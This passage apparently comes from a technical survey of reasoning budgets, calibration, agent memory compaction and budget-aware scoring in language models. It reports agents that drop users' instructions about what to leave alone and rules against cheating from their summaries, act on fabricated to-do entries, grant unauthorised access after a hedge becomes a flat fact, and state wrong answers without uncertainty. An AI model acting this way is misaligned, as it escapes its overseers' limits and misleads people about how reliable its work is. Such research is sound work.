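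*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang et al., 2025) compared low, medium and high reasoning effort in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. Averaged over all five tests, deeper reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration, although the paper concludes that the models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning. The results varied by task. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, accuracy rose only slightly and the ECE rose by much more.

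Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) report the most negative results in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Scientists had labelled each statement with low, medium, high or very high confidence, and the model had to guess the label. It got 41.7% right without thinking, 45.0% with the best small budget (between 64 and 192 tokens), 35.7% with 768 tokens and 41.7% again with the maximum of 24,576. Its average guess was 6% too high without thinking and 21.3% too high with 384 tokens. In a similar test on causes of cancer, accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as the model started thinking.

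The gain from 41.7% to 45.0% is only ten statements out of 300, which could easily be chance. The fall to 35.7% is larger, but it is the lowest result among many budgets, so chance may explain part of it too.

### Why the results differ

Much of the conflict disappears once one separates changes in confidence from changes in accuracy. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, then

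ECE = average confidence − accuracy

More thinking therefore improves such a model's calibration exactly when it raises accuracy more than confidence. On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8 points and the ECE fell by 5.5, so by this formula average confidence rose by about 5 points. On SimpleQA, more thinking could raise accuracy only a little, so the extra confidence made calibration worse.

A model can improve its ECE without getting better at judging its own reliability. If it always reports 90% confidence and longer thinking raises its accuracy from 60% to 75%, its ECE falls from 0.30 to 0.15, although its confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Mei and colleagues found that every model they tested had a lower ECE on tests where its accuracy was higher. The link was strong, though weaker for Claude.

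Whether accuracy can rise depends on the task. Thinking can bring out what follows from the things a model knows, but it can't restore a fact that the model never stored. The same applies to guessing the label that a panel of scientists chose. When Lacombe and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Flash search the web, its accuracy jumped to 88.3%. (The published IPCC reports print the label after each statement, so the searches may simply have found the answers.)

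Trivia questions also depend on stored facts, yet slow thinking improved calibration on them. This may be because thinking brings up alternative answers, which give the model reason to doubt its answer even when it doesn't change it. The results may also differ because the trivia experiment compared slow thinking with none, whereas Mei and colleagues compared more thinking with less. The first few hundred tokens of thinking may improve calibration even if the next few thousand don't.

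The studies also measure different things:

| Study | Comparison | What "confidence" means | Effect of more thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* | Slow thinking against little or none | Belief in the model's own answer | Better calibration |
| Mei and colleagues, GPQA | High effort against low | Belief in the model's own answer | Much higher accuracy, better calibration |
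| Mei and colleagues, SimpleQA | High effort against low | Belief in the model's own answer | Slightly higher accuracy, worse calibration |
| Lacombe and colleagues | Budgets from 0 to 24,576 tokens | A guess at the scientists' confidence | Guesses too high, no lasting gain in accuracy |

In the climate test, a model that is certain the scientists chose "low" counts as having low confidence. The test therefore does not measure calibration in the usual sense. The rising guesses show a growing bias in the model's estimates of the scientists' confidence, rather than growing confidence in its own answers.

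Mei and colleagues also found that, on questions a model got wrong at every effort level, ECE rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude between low and high effort. Accuracy on these questions is zero by definition, so ECE is just the average confidence, and it can rise even when the model's overall calibration improves. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly at low effort, with 80% confidence in every answer, and 60 at high effort, with 87% confidence. Its overall gap shrinks from 30 points to 27, but on the 40 questions it always gets wrong, its ECE rises from 80 points to 87. The finding does show that longer thinking can make a wrong answer more convincing, which matters to anyone who relies on that answer.

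Newer models have replaced all of these. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* tested the accuracy of some later ones in August 2026, but not their calibration. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 200 attempted proofs, first with about 2,400 reasoning tokens each and then with about 10,400. Its pass-or-fail verdicts matched the reference grades 84% of the time in both cases, though the longer runs cost four times as much. Ten verdicts changed, but the changes cancelled out. GPT-OSS-120B improved from 72% at its lowest reasoning effort to 84% at its highest. If an overconfident model's accuracy has stopped rising, as Gemini's had here, more thinking can improve its calibration only by lowering its confidence.

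### Early commitment to an answer

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) proposes that a model's confidence can rise without a gain in accuracy because the model settles on an answer early and then generates reasoning to support it. The paper calls this *hypothesis lock-in*. In this simplified account, the model's first few tokens amount to a guess. Each later token depends on the text so far, so tokens that support the guess are more likely than tokens that contradict it. The model then bases its confidence on how consistent the whole trace is.

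In this account, the first guess alone determines whether the answer is right, while confidence grows with the length of the trace. If the first guess is right 60% of the time, and longer thinking raises the stated confidence from 70% to 95%, the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 10 percentage points to 35. The model would lack the second part of open-mindedness, because further thinking would never change its answer. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that real models sometimes correct themselves partway through.

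Their experiment offers little support for the idea. They used 47 trick questions and set the budget by instruction, from answering directly to working through the problem in several ways. Only 574 of 1,368 responses contained a usable answer and confidence. If unsure models tend to give unusable responses, this selection makes the rest look overconfident. The larger of their two models was tested only without thinking, so the comparison rests on a single model, Llama-3.1-8B:

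| Budget | Accuracy | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 0.044 |
| Light | 73.2% | 0.104 |
| Medium | 65.3% | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 0.015 |

The reported ECE is highest with a light budget and lowest with a heavy one, whereas lock-in predicts that it keeps growing with the budget. The figures also contradict each other. With the heavy budget, average confidence was about 98.4%, 24.5 points above accuracy. The ECE can't be smaller than this gap, because overconfidence in one group doesn't cancel underconfidence in another, yet the reported value is 0.015, or 1.5 points. If the averages are right, accuracy rose by 28 points between no thinking and heavy thinking while confidence rose by only 3, which is the opposite of what lock-in predicts.

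Two findings do fit the idea of lock-in. The model gave the same wrong answer to a logic puzzle, with 100% confidence, both without thinking and with a light budget. Mei and colleagues also found that confidence rose on questions their models always got wrong. A better test would interrupt the same trace at several points and ask for an answer and a confidence each time. If lock-in occurs, then on questions the model gets wrong, the answer would stay the same while the confidence rose.

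If a model is biased toward its own reasoning, a new copy of the model might judge that reasoning better. Mei and colleagues gave each trace to a new copy of the same model and asked it to estimate the probability that the answer was correct. Asking the copy to look for flaws made o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 less overconfident, especially on SimpleQA, while a neutral request slightly worsened calibration on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident when it reviewed its own traces, so the method needs testing on each model.

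Hiremath and Hiremath suggest a stopping rule instead. At regular intervals, the system generates several independent continuations of the trace and calculates the share that reach the current answer. It stops once its stated confidence exceeds this share by more than, say, 10 percentage points. They did not test the rule, and they point out that it fails when all the continuations agree on the same wrong answer. The system also reports its stated confidence after stopping, even though it stopped because that confidence was too high. Reporting the share of continuations that agree would make more sense.

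### Thinking past the answer

Early commitment wastes tokens as well as distorting confidence. *Overthinking* means continuing to reason after it stops improving the answer. *Forget Faster, Think Shorter* (Mia and Amini, 2026) cites an analysis in which 52% to 88% of thinking tokens came after the answer was already recoverable from the trace. A model may use some of these tokens to check its answer, but they are an obvious place to save when the budget is tight.

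In November 2026, Mia and Amini reported that making a model's memory fade faster shortens its thinking. They studied Qwen3.5 models, in which three quarters of the layers that process context are *recurrent*. A recurrent layer compresses the earlier text into a memory of fixed size, whose contents fade at a rate set in training. The remaining layers can access the full text.

Mia and Amini multiplied every fading rate by the same factor and changed nothing else. If a layer would otherwise keep 81% of a stored value over some stretch of text, doubling the rate squares that share, leaving 66%. They chose a factor of two on one set of problems and then tested it on MATH-500, a separate set of 500 maths problems:

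| Model size (parameters) | Change in thinking length | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | −11.7% | +10.0 points |
| 4 billion | −17.2% | +1.6 points |
| 9 billion | −18.6% | +1.6 points |

Only the smallest model's gain in accuracy is clearly more than chance, and most of it came from finishing more responses within the token limit. Each response had a limit of 34,000 tokens, and unfinished ones counted as wrong. The edited model finished 79 of the 161 problems that the original left unfinished. Among finished responses, accuracy fell from 97.6% to 94.1%, though the two models finished different sets of problems. With a limit of 81,920 tokens, thinking was still about a fifth to a quarter shorter, with no detectable change in accuracy.

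Slower forgetting instead lengthened thinking in all 18 combinations of model, test and setting, and lowered accuracy in 17 of them. When Mia and Amini halved the fading rates of the smallest model, its accuracy on one test fell from 66.5% to 25.0%, and many of its traces got stuck in loops. But forgetting too fast also hurts accuracy, which fell at some settings that more than doubled the fading rates.

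The experiments don't show why this works. The frequency of phrases that signal rechecking barely changed, which is evidence against the explanation that faster forgetting makes a model recheck less. Faster forgetting might loosen a model's attachment to its first idea, but Mia and Amini did not measure confidence. They also tested only mathematics, where a model can work out again what it has forgotten. Forgetting might do more harm with a long legal document.

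### Training for interruption

Standard training rewards only the answer at the end of a complete trace, so a model has no reason to reach a usable answer sooner. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, train models to cope with interruption at any point. Their method, AnytimeReasoner, works as follows:

1. The model thinks about a maths problem for up to 8,000 tokens.
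2. The system cuts the trace at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. At each cut, it inserts a marker that ends the thinking and a heading for the final answer, and the model writes several short answers.
3. A program checks these answers. The reward for the trace is the share of correct answers at each cut, weighted by the probability of that budget.

If the four cuts have equal weights, a trace that leads to the right answer from token 3,000 onwards succeeds at three of them and earns a reward of 3/4. One that does so only from token 7,000 earns 1/4. Standard training would give both the same reward. The method also gives more credit to the tokens that led to the first correct answer than to those that came after it, so the model learns which parts of its thinking were useful.

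Qi and colleagues applied this to a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives its average accuracy on five maths tests:

| Training | Average over 32 budgets up to 8,000 tokens | At 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 39.8% | 45.6% |
| Standard training | 43.0% | 50.7% |
| New method, rewarding thinking only at 8,000 tokens | 44.9% | 52.7% |
| New method, rewarding thinking at all four cuts equally | 46.0% | 52.5% |

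Training for interruption didn't noticeably hurt the model when it had its full budget. Rewarding the thinking at earlier cutoffs accounts for only 1.1 of the 3 points gained over standard training. The rest came from less noisy estimates of which tokens helped and from separate training on answering from unfinished traces.

A model trained this way doesn't need to know its budget in advance. An online service can interrupt it when many users are waiting, or let it continue from where it stopped when there is time to spare.

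In a successor, *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking*, Rahman, Karim and colleagues (April 2026) give up this advantage by telling the model its budget at the start, as with a contract algorithm, so that it can plan. During training, they give smaller budgets to types of problem that the model already solves well. They add a bonus when further thinking turns a wrong answer into a right one, and a penalty when it turns a right answer into a wrong one. With 512 tokens, their model solved 52.7% of a set of competition problems, compared with 48.6% for AnytimeReasoner. With 4,096 tokens, the scores were 71.8% and 70.1%. These results need independent confirmation because the paper's text contradicts its tables in places, for example by describing a score of 61.5% as surpassing one of 62.4%.

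### Confidence before and after thinking

Both methods reward correct answers but not honest confidence. A model that has learned to give its best guess whenever someone interrupts it also needs to indicate how good that guess is. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) argues that a reasoning model should state its confidence twice, because its information changes as it thinks. Before thinking, it can only estimate its chance of solving the question, but afterwards it can estimate the chance that its specific answer is right.

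Each estimate has its own target in training. Suppose the model attempts a question eight times and gets it right six times. The target for its confidence before thinking is 75% in every attempt. The target for its confidence afterwards is 100% in the six successful attempts and 0% in the other two. For each estimate, the model receives a reward of

1 − (confidence − target)²

It also receives a reward for a correct answer. Without that, it could score well by giving wrong answers with low confidence.

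Using the wrong target does more damage after thinking than before. Before thinking, the model can't know which attempts will succeed, so if it is trained on targets of 100% and 0% that average 75%, its best estimate is still 75%, and the wrong target only makes the training signal noisier. But if the target after thinking is 75% for every attempt, the model learns to ignore evidence that a particular answer is wrong.

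Finlay and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on maths problems with numerical answers. The third column below gives the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50% if the confidence were uninformative:

| Training | ECE | Right answer ranked above wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding correct answers only | 0.211 | 50% | 78.9% |
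| Best method with one confidence estimate | 0.059 | 78% | 78.9% |
| CALIBER | 0.028 | 81% | 78.0% |

Before any of this training, the model's stated confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones 64% of the time. Training only for correct answers therefore made the model more accurate but removed the little information in its confidence.

Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets and found evidence that matching each estimate to its own target matters. On the maths problems, the 7-billion-parameter model did about equally well either way. On three other sets of questions, both this model and a larger one had a lower ECE with the correct targets. The advantage was large for the larger model on GPQA, where its ECE was 0.025 with the correct targets and 0.143 with the swapped ones.

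The smaller model was still far too confident where it knew little. On SimpleQA, it got only 5% of questions right and its ECE was 0.296, though that is much better than the 0.789 after training for correct answers alone. On the three other sets of questions, thinking raised its confidence by an average of 5.0 points when its answer was right and lowered it by 3.6 when it was wrong. These shifts are too small to reveal most individual mistakes.

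A model's confidence before thinking could also help a system divide a budget between questions, since getting this estimate takes only a few tokens. If a model gives itself a 5% chance on one question and 60% on another, the system might look up the first and spend its thinking tokens on the second. But Finlay and colleagues did not vary the budget. A model's chance of solving a question depends on how long it can think, so a system with changing budgets would need a separate estimate for each budget.

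## An agent that must summarise its own past

A token budget limits how long a model can think about one question. On a task that takes hours or days, the model also has to keep track of what it has already done. An *agent* is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a web search or a code editor, and reading the results. At each step it rereads the record of the task so far, but it can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. When the record nears this limit, the agent typically writes a summary, drops the older text and continues from the summary. Developers call this *compaction*.

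Agents often keep a full transcript on disk, but rereading it takes too much computation. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) considers a coding session with a history of 800,000 tokens. At the prices and speed of Claude Fable 5, writing a fresh 100,000-token summary of that history would add $13 and at least 26 minutes to every request. Agents such as Codex and Claude Code therefore keep using the old summary and base the next one on it.

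### What a bare conclusion leaves out

A note that contains only a conclusion does not show how much evidence supports it. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) illustrates this with a coin whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. After k heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

An agent that starts with a uniform prior over a coin's bias should put the chance of heads at 60% after seeing either 2 heads in 3 tosses or 59 in 98. If five more heads follow, it should move to 80% in the first case but only to 62% in the second. If its note contains just "60%", it can't tell which update to make. Storing the numbers of heads and tosses instead takes a few more bits and loses nothing relevant.

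Most evidence can't be reduced to two numbers, so the agent has to guess which details it will need. Yao (2026) gives the example of a paragraph about the poet Pushkin in *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*. A method that shortens the paragraph to answer whether Pushkin was a published author deletes the sentences about his transfer from the capital in 1820, but the next question is about that transfer. A longer summary reduces this risk, but *KVMem* (2026) notes that it uses more of the context window.

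Summaries can also use their space badly. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a list of 15,000 items and told it that it would only be asked whether particular items were on the list. After compaction, the answers were hardly better than guesses. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for approximate membership tests, made substantially fewer errors in the same space.

### How doubts turn into facts

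A summary can easily lose words like "probably" and "reportedly", because a sentence still makes sense without them. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested mem0 and LangMem, two products that extract facts from conversations for agents to use later. Both turned a tentative remark that Alice had become an administrator into a statement of fact every time, while a store that kept the original wording never did.

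Kwon then gave such notes to agents that decide on access requests. In the scenario, Alice had only a viewer's rights. Given a note with the flat statement that she was an administrator, all five models wrongly granted 81% of her requests. With "probably" added, they granted 0% to 40%. Adding a claim that the information came from an official record made no difference.

Labelling the memory "unverified" did not work reliably. Telling the agents to distrust it made them refer every request to a human, even when the memory was correct. Three models that could also check a directory of access rights made no mistakes and referred no requests to a human. However, the directory in this test was always right.

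It also helps to write doubts in a form that is harder to cut. Kwon's follow-up, *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026), wrote 60 claims in two ways, with the doubt either in a bracketed aside or in a labelled field such as "CERTAINTY: rumor". A model then compressed them heavily:

| What happened to the claim (Claude Haiku 4.5, 360 trials each) | Labelled field | Bracketed aside |
|---|---|---|
| Kept, with its doubt | 109 | 52 |
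| Kept as plain fact | 52 | 80 |
| Dropped | 199 | 228 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept more of the doubts, but the labelled field's advantage was again about 15 percentage points. Making the aside longer did not help.

### Summaries of summaries

These losses can build up when an agent repeatedly rewrites its notes. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) had models paraphrase medical reports several times. In one case, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), AI systems passed texts along a chain, and the texts lost two thirds of their details within 20 retellings. Hedges and quotations disappeared quickly, while places and organisations tended to survive.

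*MaxIM* (2026) proves that if each update loses at most a certain amount of relevant information, then t updates lose at most t times that amount. The loss can be zero if the note has room for the agent's whole belief and the agent can compute its new belief from only the old belief and the new observation, as with the two counts for the coin.

Rewriting notes can make them less useful even when all the evidence is correct. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without notes and had it write down general lessons from the correct solutions. It still solved every puzzle when it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, but when it revised its notes after each puzzle, it could solve only about half the puzzles after ten rounds.

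In another test, agents had full control over their own notes, but their accuracy still rose and then fell:

| Model | Without notes | Best result with notes | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Part of the fall may be chance, because the best of many results is likely to be a lucky one. The comparison with no notes avoids this problem, and only Claude Sonnet 5 still did better with notes than without them at the end.

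Zhang and colleagues found that agents allowed to keep raw records of past puzzles were about twice as accurate as agents forced to turn everything into lessons. But raw records grow without limit. An agent can instead add each new conclusion to its notes without changing the old ones, as *ConCise* (2026) proposes. This avoids losing information through repeated rewriting, though the notes still get longer with every round.

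Summaries can also introduce errors. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) studied 667 summaries written with the prompt of OpenClaw, a widely used agent system. Up to 68% of the to-do items had no basis in the tools' output or the previous summary. In one task, a user wanted to send a friend the movie titles the friend had asked for. The summary recorded this as an instruction to send the movie list, so the agent sent every title.

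In 29 of 35 failed runs, the agent caused the failure by acting on an entry in the summary. Min and Chen then had a second model remove entries that had no source. This raised the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts by 2 to 9 percentage points.

### BeliefMem: several conclusions with probabilities

Suppose an online service times out several times and an agent notes "API X failed". The agent then avoids the service and never finds out that the problem was a temporary limit on requests. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a *self-reinforcing error*. Its system, BeliefMem, instead stores several candidate conclusions, such as "the service is down" and "the service is limiting requests", each with a probability. The agent sees all of them when it looks up the service.

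When new evidence supports a candidate, BeliefMem raises its probability from p using the *noisy-OR* rule:

new p = 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − s)

Here s is a language model's estimate of the strength of the new evidence. If p and s are both 0.6, the new probability is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. The rule treats each piece of evidence as a separate chance to establish the conclusion, so the conclusion fails only if both pieces fail. If both come from the same source, such as one error message that appears in two logs, the second adds nothing and the probability should stay at 0.6. With five copies of the message, the rule would give 99%, the maximum that BeliefMem allows.

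The rule can overstate even independent evidence. If an agent starts at 50% and each of two observations would justify 60% on its own, Bayes' rule gives 69% for both together, not 84%.

BeliefMem cuts a candidate's probability to 25%, however high it was, when evidence supports a rival. One such observation can undo twenty earlier ones, and one new supporting observation of strength 0.6 then raises the probability to 70%. The system revises its conclusions quickly, but it gives the latest observation too much weight.

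Liao and colleagues tested BeliefMem on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation:

| Memory | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| ReadAgent, the best competing system | 54% |
| BeliefMem with all 3,000 records | 59% |
| BeliefMem with 1,500 records | 60% |
| The same, with the probabilities hidden | 52% |
| The same, with only the likeliest conclusion | 29% |

On this test, keeping the alternatives mattered more than showing their probabilities. The lead over ReadAgent is less certain, because BeliefMem completed only 53% of the tasks when it had 2,000 records. The records came from expert demonstrations, so this test doesn't show whether an agent can escape its own mistakes. On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, BeliefMem scored 42.4 out of 100 for word overlap with the correct answers, compared with a published score of 41.0 for mem0 using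 the same model.

In a separate experiment, Liao and colleagues tested correction directly on 102 cases in which a seriously wrong conclusion ranked high in memory and the right one did not appear among the top results. They made ten updates, each with a randomly chosen valid or misleading observation. BeliefMem ended up ranking the right conclusion above the wrong one nearly twice as often as a memory that stored single conclusions, and took 4.75 updates on average to do so.

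Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the stored probabilities are not guaranteed to converge on the truth. They also describe the numbers as confidence scores rather than calibrated probabilities. An agent can use them to decide which explanation to check first, but it shouldn't assume that conclusions stored at 84% are true 84% of the time.

### When new findings contradict old beliefs

An agent also brings beliefs to a task from its training. Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, studied what happens when these conflict with what the agent finds. They tested five combinations of a language model and agent software. For each, they chose questions that the model got wrong without tools and whose wrong answer it stood by when asked again. The agent then worked on these questions with its tools, and GPT-5 graded three things:

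- *Identify*: did the agent notice a conflict or a gap in its knowledge while working?
- *Solve*: after noticing it, did the agent make a new tool call, avoid exact repeats of earlier calls and finish the task?
- *Escalate*: if the final answer was wrong, did it admit any uncertainty?

Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 55% of these questions right on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web searches. It scored 90% on Identify, a measure that penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms, but only 38% on Solve. It expressed no uncertainty in any of its wrong answers. On MoNaCo, whose questions require information from many documents, GPT-5 in the OpenHands software expressed uncertainty in only 1.6% of its wrong answers.

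In runs that ended with a wrong answer, mentions of the right answer were most common in the first tenth, so the agents had often come across it early on. The study doesn't show why they didn't use it or mention the conflict at the end. They may have lost track of it, or their training may have rewarded confident answers.

Sun and colleagues then added an instruction to consider other readings of the evidence and name unresolved conflicts. GPT-5's Escalate score on MoNaCo rose from 1.6% to 60.7%, but its accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2%. The models can evidently express doubt when asked, though accuracy fell in most combinations. The scores are approximate because GPT-5 assigned them, and its grades matched the majority of three human annotators in only 70% of the Identify cases and 72% of the Escalate cases they checked.

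### When a short note is enough

Richer notes use more context and computation. Suppose an agent's summary contains 500 conclusions of 20 tokens each. Storing four candidates for each instead of one would add 30,000 tokens. At $10 per million input tokens, that adds $0.30 to every step, or $60 over 200 steps, before any discount for text the model has already read. BeliefMem limits the added tokens by retrieving only the most relevant entries, with at most four candidates each, but writing and updating its memory still takes more computation than a simple store.

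An agent can record a conclusion such as "All tests passed" without listing its doubts if it can easily rerun the tests. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each scored about the same whether they summarised often or rarely during long programming and research tasks in which their work stayed on disk. Severe compression is riskier. In *CompAct-Bench* (2026), agents whose context shrank to a tenth of its length completed only 46% to 69% of tasks they had reliably solved before.

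Instructions often exist only in the context, so the agent can't recover them from its files. One task used by Salle and colleagues had three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one rule, and the tenth left out about two. In real coding sessions, summaries lost 6% of users' requirements about what to build but 37% of their instructions about what to leave alone. Since such instructions are usually short, an agent should copy them word for word into every summary.

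The agent should also record its evidence and doubts when a conclusion would stop it from looking further. It doesn't always need a system like BeliefMem for this. Instead of "API X failed", it could write "API X timed out three times between 2:00 and 2:05, cause unknown, try again tomorrow". This takes only a few more tokens and prompts the agent to retry the API, which could show that it works after all.

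## How to score reasoning done under a budget

Tests of language models usually report accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. When the budget is fixed, accuracy doesn't distinguish questions the model got wrong from questions it didn't finish. Suppose a model has up to 2,000 tokens for each of 100 questions. It gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and reaches the limit before finishing the other 40. Its accuracy is 50% on all 100 questions but 83% on the 60 it finished.

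The two figures can also move in opposite directions. Suppose that the same run looked like this halfway through:

| Tokens per question | Right | Wrong | Unfinished | Accuracy overall | Accuracy among finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 | 5 | 55 | 40% | 89% |
| 2,000 | 50 | 10 | 40 | 50% | 83% |

The extra tokens raise overall accuracy but lower accuracy among finished answers, because the model finishes the easier questions first. Neither figure shows how accurate the model would be with still more tokens. If it finished the other 40 questions, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 90%.

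### Right, wrong and unfinished as separate outcomes

Medical statisticians have a similar problem when they study deaths from heart disease. Some patients die of something else first, and others are still alive when the study ends. Statisticians use a standard method called *competing risks* to estimate a separate rate for each cause of death among the patients still alive.

Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, apply this to language models, with tokens in place of time. At each point, they estimate how fast the unfinished responses are turning into right answers and how fast they are turning into wrong ones. In the invented test, 40% of responses finish right and 5% finish wrong in the first 1,000 tokens. Of the 55 that remain, 10 (18%) finish right and 5 (9%) finish wrong in the next 1,000. The chance of a right answer within 2,000 tokens is therefore 0.40 + 0.55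 × 0.18 = 0.50. At every budget,

P(right by now) + P(wrong by now) + P(still unfinished) = 1

A response that hits the limit still counts as evidence, since it shows that the model needed more than that many tokens.

Jiang and colleagues had ten models answer 2,787 competition maths questions ten times each, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. That gave 278,700 responses, of which 3.4% hit the limit. These are the results for four of the models on the 1,387 questions set aside for testing:

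| Model | Right | Wrong | Unfinished | Accuracy among finished answers | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4 31B | 97.3% | 2.4% | 0.3% | 97.6% | 595 |
| Qwen3.6 35B A3B | 94.8% | 1.9% | 3.3% | 98.1% | 1,062 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 88.2% | 2.1% | 9.7% | 97.7% | 1,229 |
| Qwen3 14B | 87.3% | 11.7% | 0.9% | 88.2% | 730 |

The last two models have almost the same overall accuracy but fail in different ways. Qwen3.5 9B mostly runs out of tokens, so a higher limit could raise its accuracy to as much as 97.9%. Qwen3 14B mostly gives wrong answers, and no limit could raise its accuracy above 88.3% unless the model also changed how it works. Accuracy among finished answers is no better on its own, because it puts Qwen3.5 9B level with Gemma4 31B, which solves many more of the questions.

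The rate of right answers rose early and then fell for all ten models. For five of them, including Gemma4 31B and Qwen3 14B, the rate of wrong answers eventually exceeded the rate of right answers, so a response that finished very late was more likely to be wrong than right.

The estimates also help predict the value of trying again. A simple formula puts the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds at 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is each attempt's chance of success. For ten attempts of 512 tokens each, this formula predicted success on 90% of questions, but the actual share was 51%. The formula fails when questions differ in ways that the predictions miss. If a model always solves half the questions and never solves the rest, p appears to be 50%, but further attempts add nothing. When Jiang and colleagues allowed for such differences, they predicted 52%.

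These results all come from maths questions with checkable answers. Nine of the ten models ran in a compressed form. All ten had their thinking mode switched off, so models that produce long reasoning traces may behave differently.

### Cutting the reasoning at checkpoints

Jiang and colleagues count a response that hits the limit as having no answer. Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data*, instead let a model write a full reasoning trace, cut the trace at a series of checkpoints, and ask the model for an answer from each shortened trace. The checkpoints come every 100 tokens, up to 800 for trip planning and from 200 to 1,600 for maths and science questions. Plotting the average score at each checkpoint gives a *budget-quality curve*, which is an anytime algorithm's performance profile measured on a language model.

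The two methods give different curves for the same model. In the invented test, asking for an answer at 2,000 tokens might turn the 40 unfinished responses into 15 right answers and 25 wrong ones, raising accuracy from 50% to 65%. A curve is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator says what happens at the limit. A model that knew its limit in advance might produce a third curve, since it could plan its work.

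Zhang and colleagues summarise each curve in one number, the *Anytime Index*:

index = area under the best-so-far curve / (width of the budget range × best score by any method)

A model that reaches a good score early gets a higher index than one that reaches the same score late. But the best-so-far curve cannot fall, so the index does not reflect any later decline. Suppose a model scores 40%, 60%, 50% and 30% at four evenly spaced checkpoints, and 60% is the best score by any method. Its best-so-far scores are 40%, 60%, 60% and 60%, which give an index of 94%. A model that scored 40% at the first checkpoint and 60% at the other three would get the same index.

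In the experiments, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 51.5% on the GPQA science questions over all checkpoints but scored only 44.3% at the last one. A prompting method called LEAP lowered that final score to 36.8%, but the index only fell from 63.8% to 63.6%. The index measures how well a model could do if someone chose its stopping point in hindsight, so a user who cannot choose that well needs to see the whole curve.

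### Measuring wasted effort

A system can also give the right answer at an unnecessary cost. Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, measure this by comparing what an agent spent with the least that would have been enough:

wasted effort = (actual cost − least cost) / least cost

Yin and Feng measure wasted effort as the effort an agent uses beyond the minimum needed, divided by that minimum. A value of 0 means no waste, and 4 means that the agent used five times the effort it needed. Effort is a weighted sum of running time, tokens, tool calls and files read. In one of their simulated tasks, the agent has to replace an icon on a web page, which takes at least 6.0 units of effort. A cautious agent that reads all seven files in the project uses 66.8, so its wasted effort is 10.1. Yin and Feng's method, E3, starts with a small plan and widens the search only if a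 check fails. It uses 9.5, for a wasted effort of 0.59.

The measure covers only successful runs, because failing with little effort is not efficient. An agent that gives up too soon can therefore score well. In the simulation, E3 solved all 121 tasks with an average wasted effort of 0.55. When Yin and Feng removed its ability to widen the search, wasted effort fell to 0.47, but the agent failed 18 tasks that looked simpler than they were. It had lost the ability to revise its first estimate of the task, which is a form of open-mindedness. Wasted effort should therefore be reported with the success rate.

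The simulation also exaggerates how much agents waste. When Yin and Feng had GPT-4o edit a real software library, it read only one to four files per task on average, even when told to read everything first. E3 used 18% fewer tokens than the prompt with that instruction and 4% fewer than a plain prompt, but each task was run only three times.

An evaluator needs to know the minimum computation a task requires to use the measure. Yin and Feng could work it out because they designed the tasks, but nobody knows the fewest tokens that an unsolved maths problem needs. This minimum also depends on knowledge that the agent may lack. If two tasks look the same and only one hides a complication, checking both is sensible, but the measure counts one of the checks as waste.

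### What a wrong answer should cost

Scoring also affects whether a model admits that it doesn't know. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold. A model with a probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

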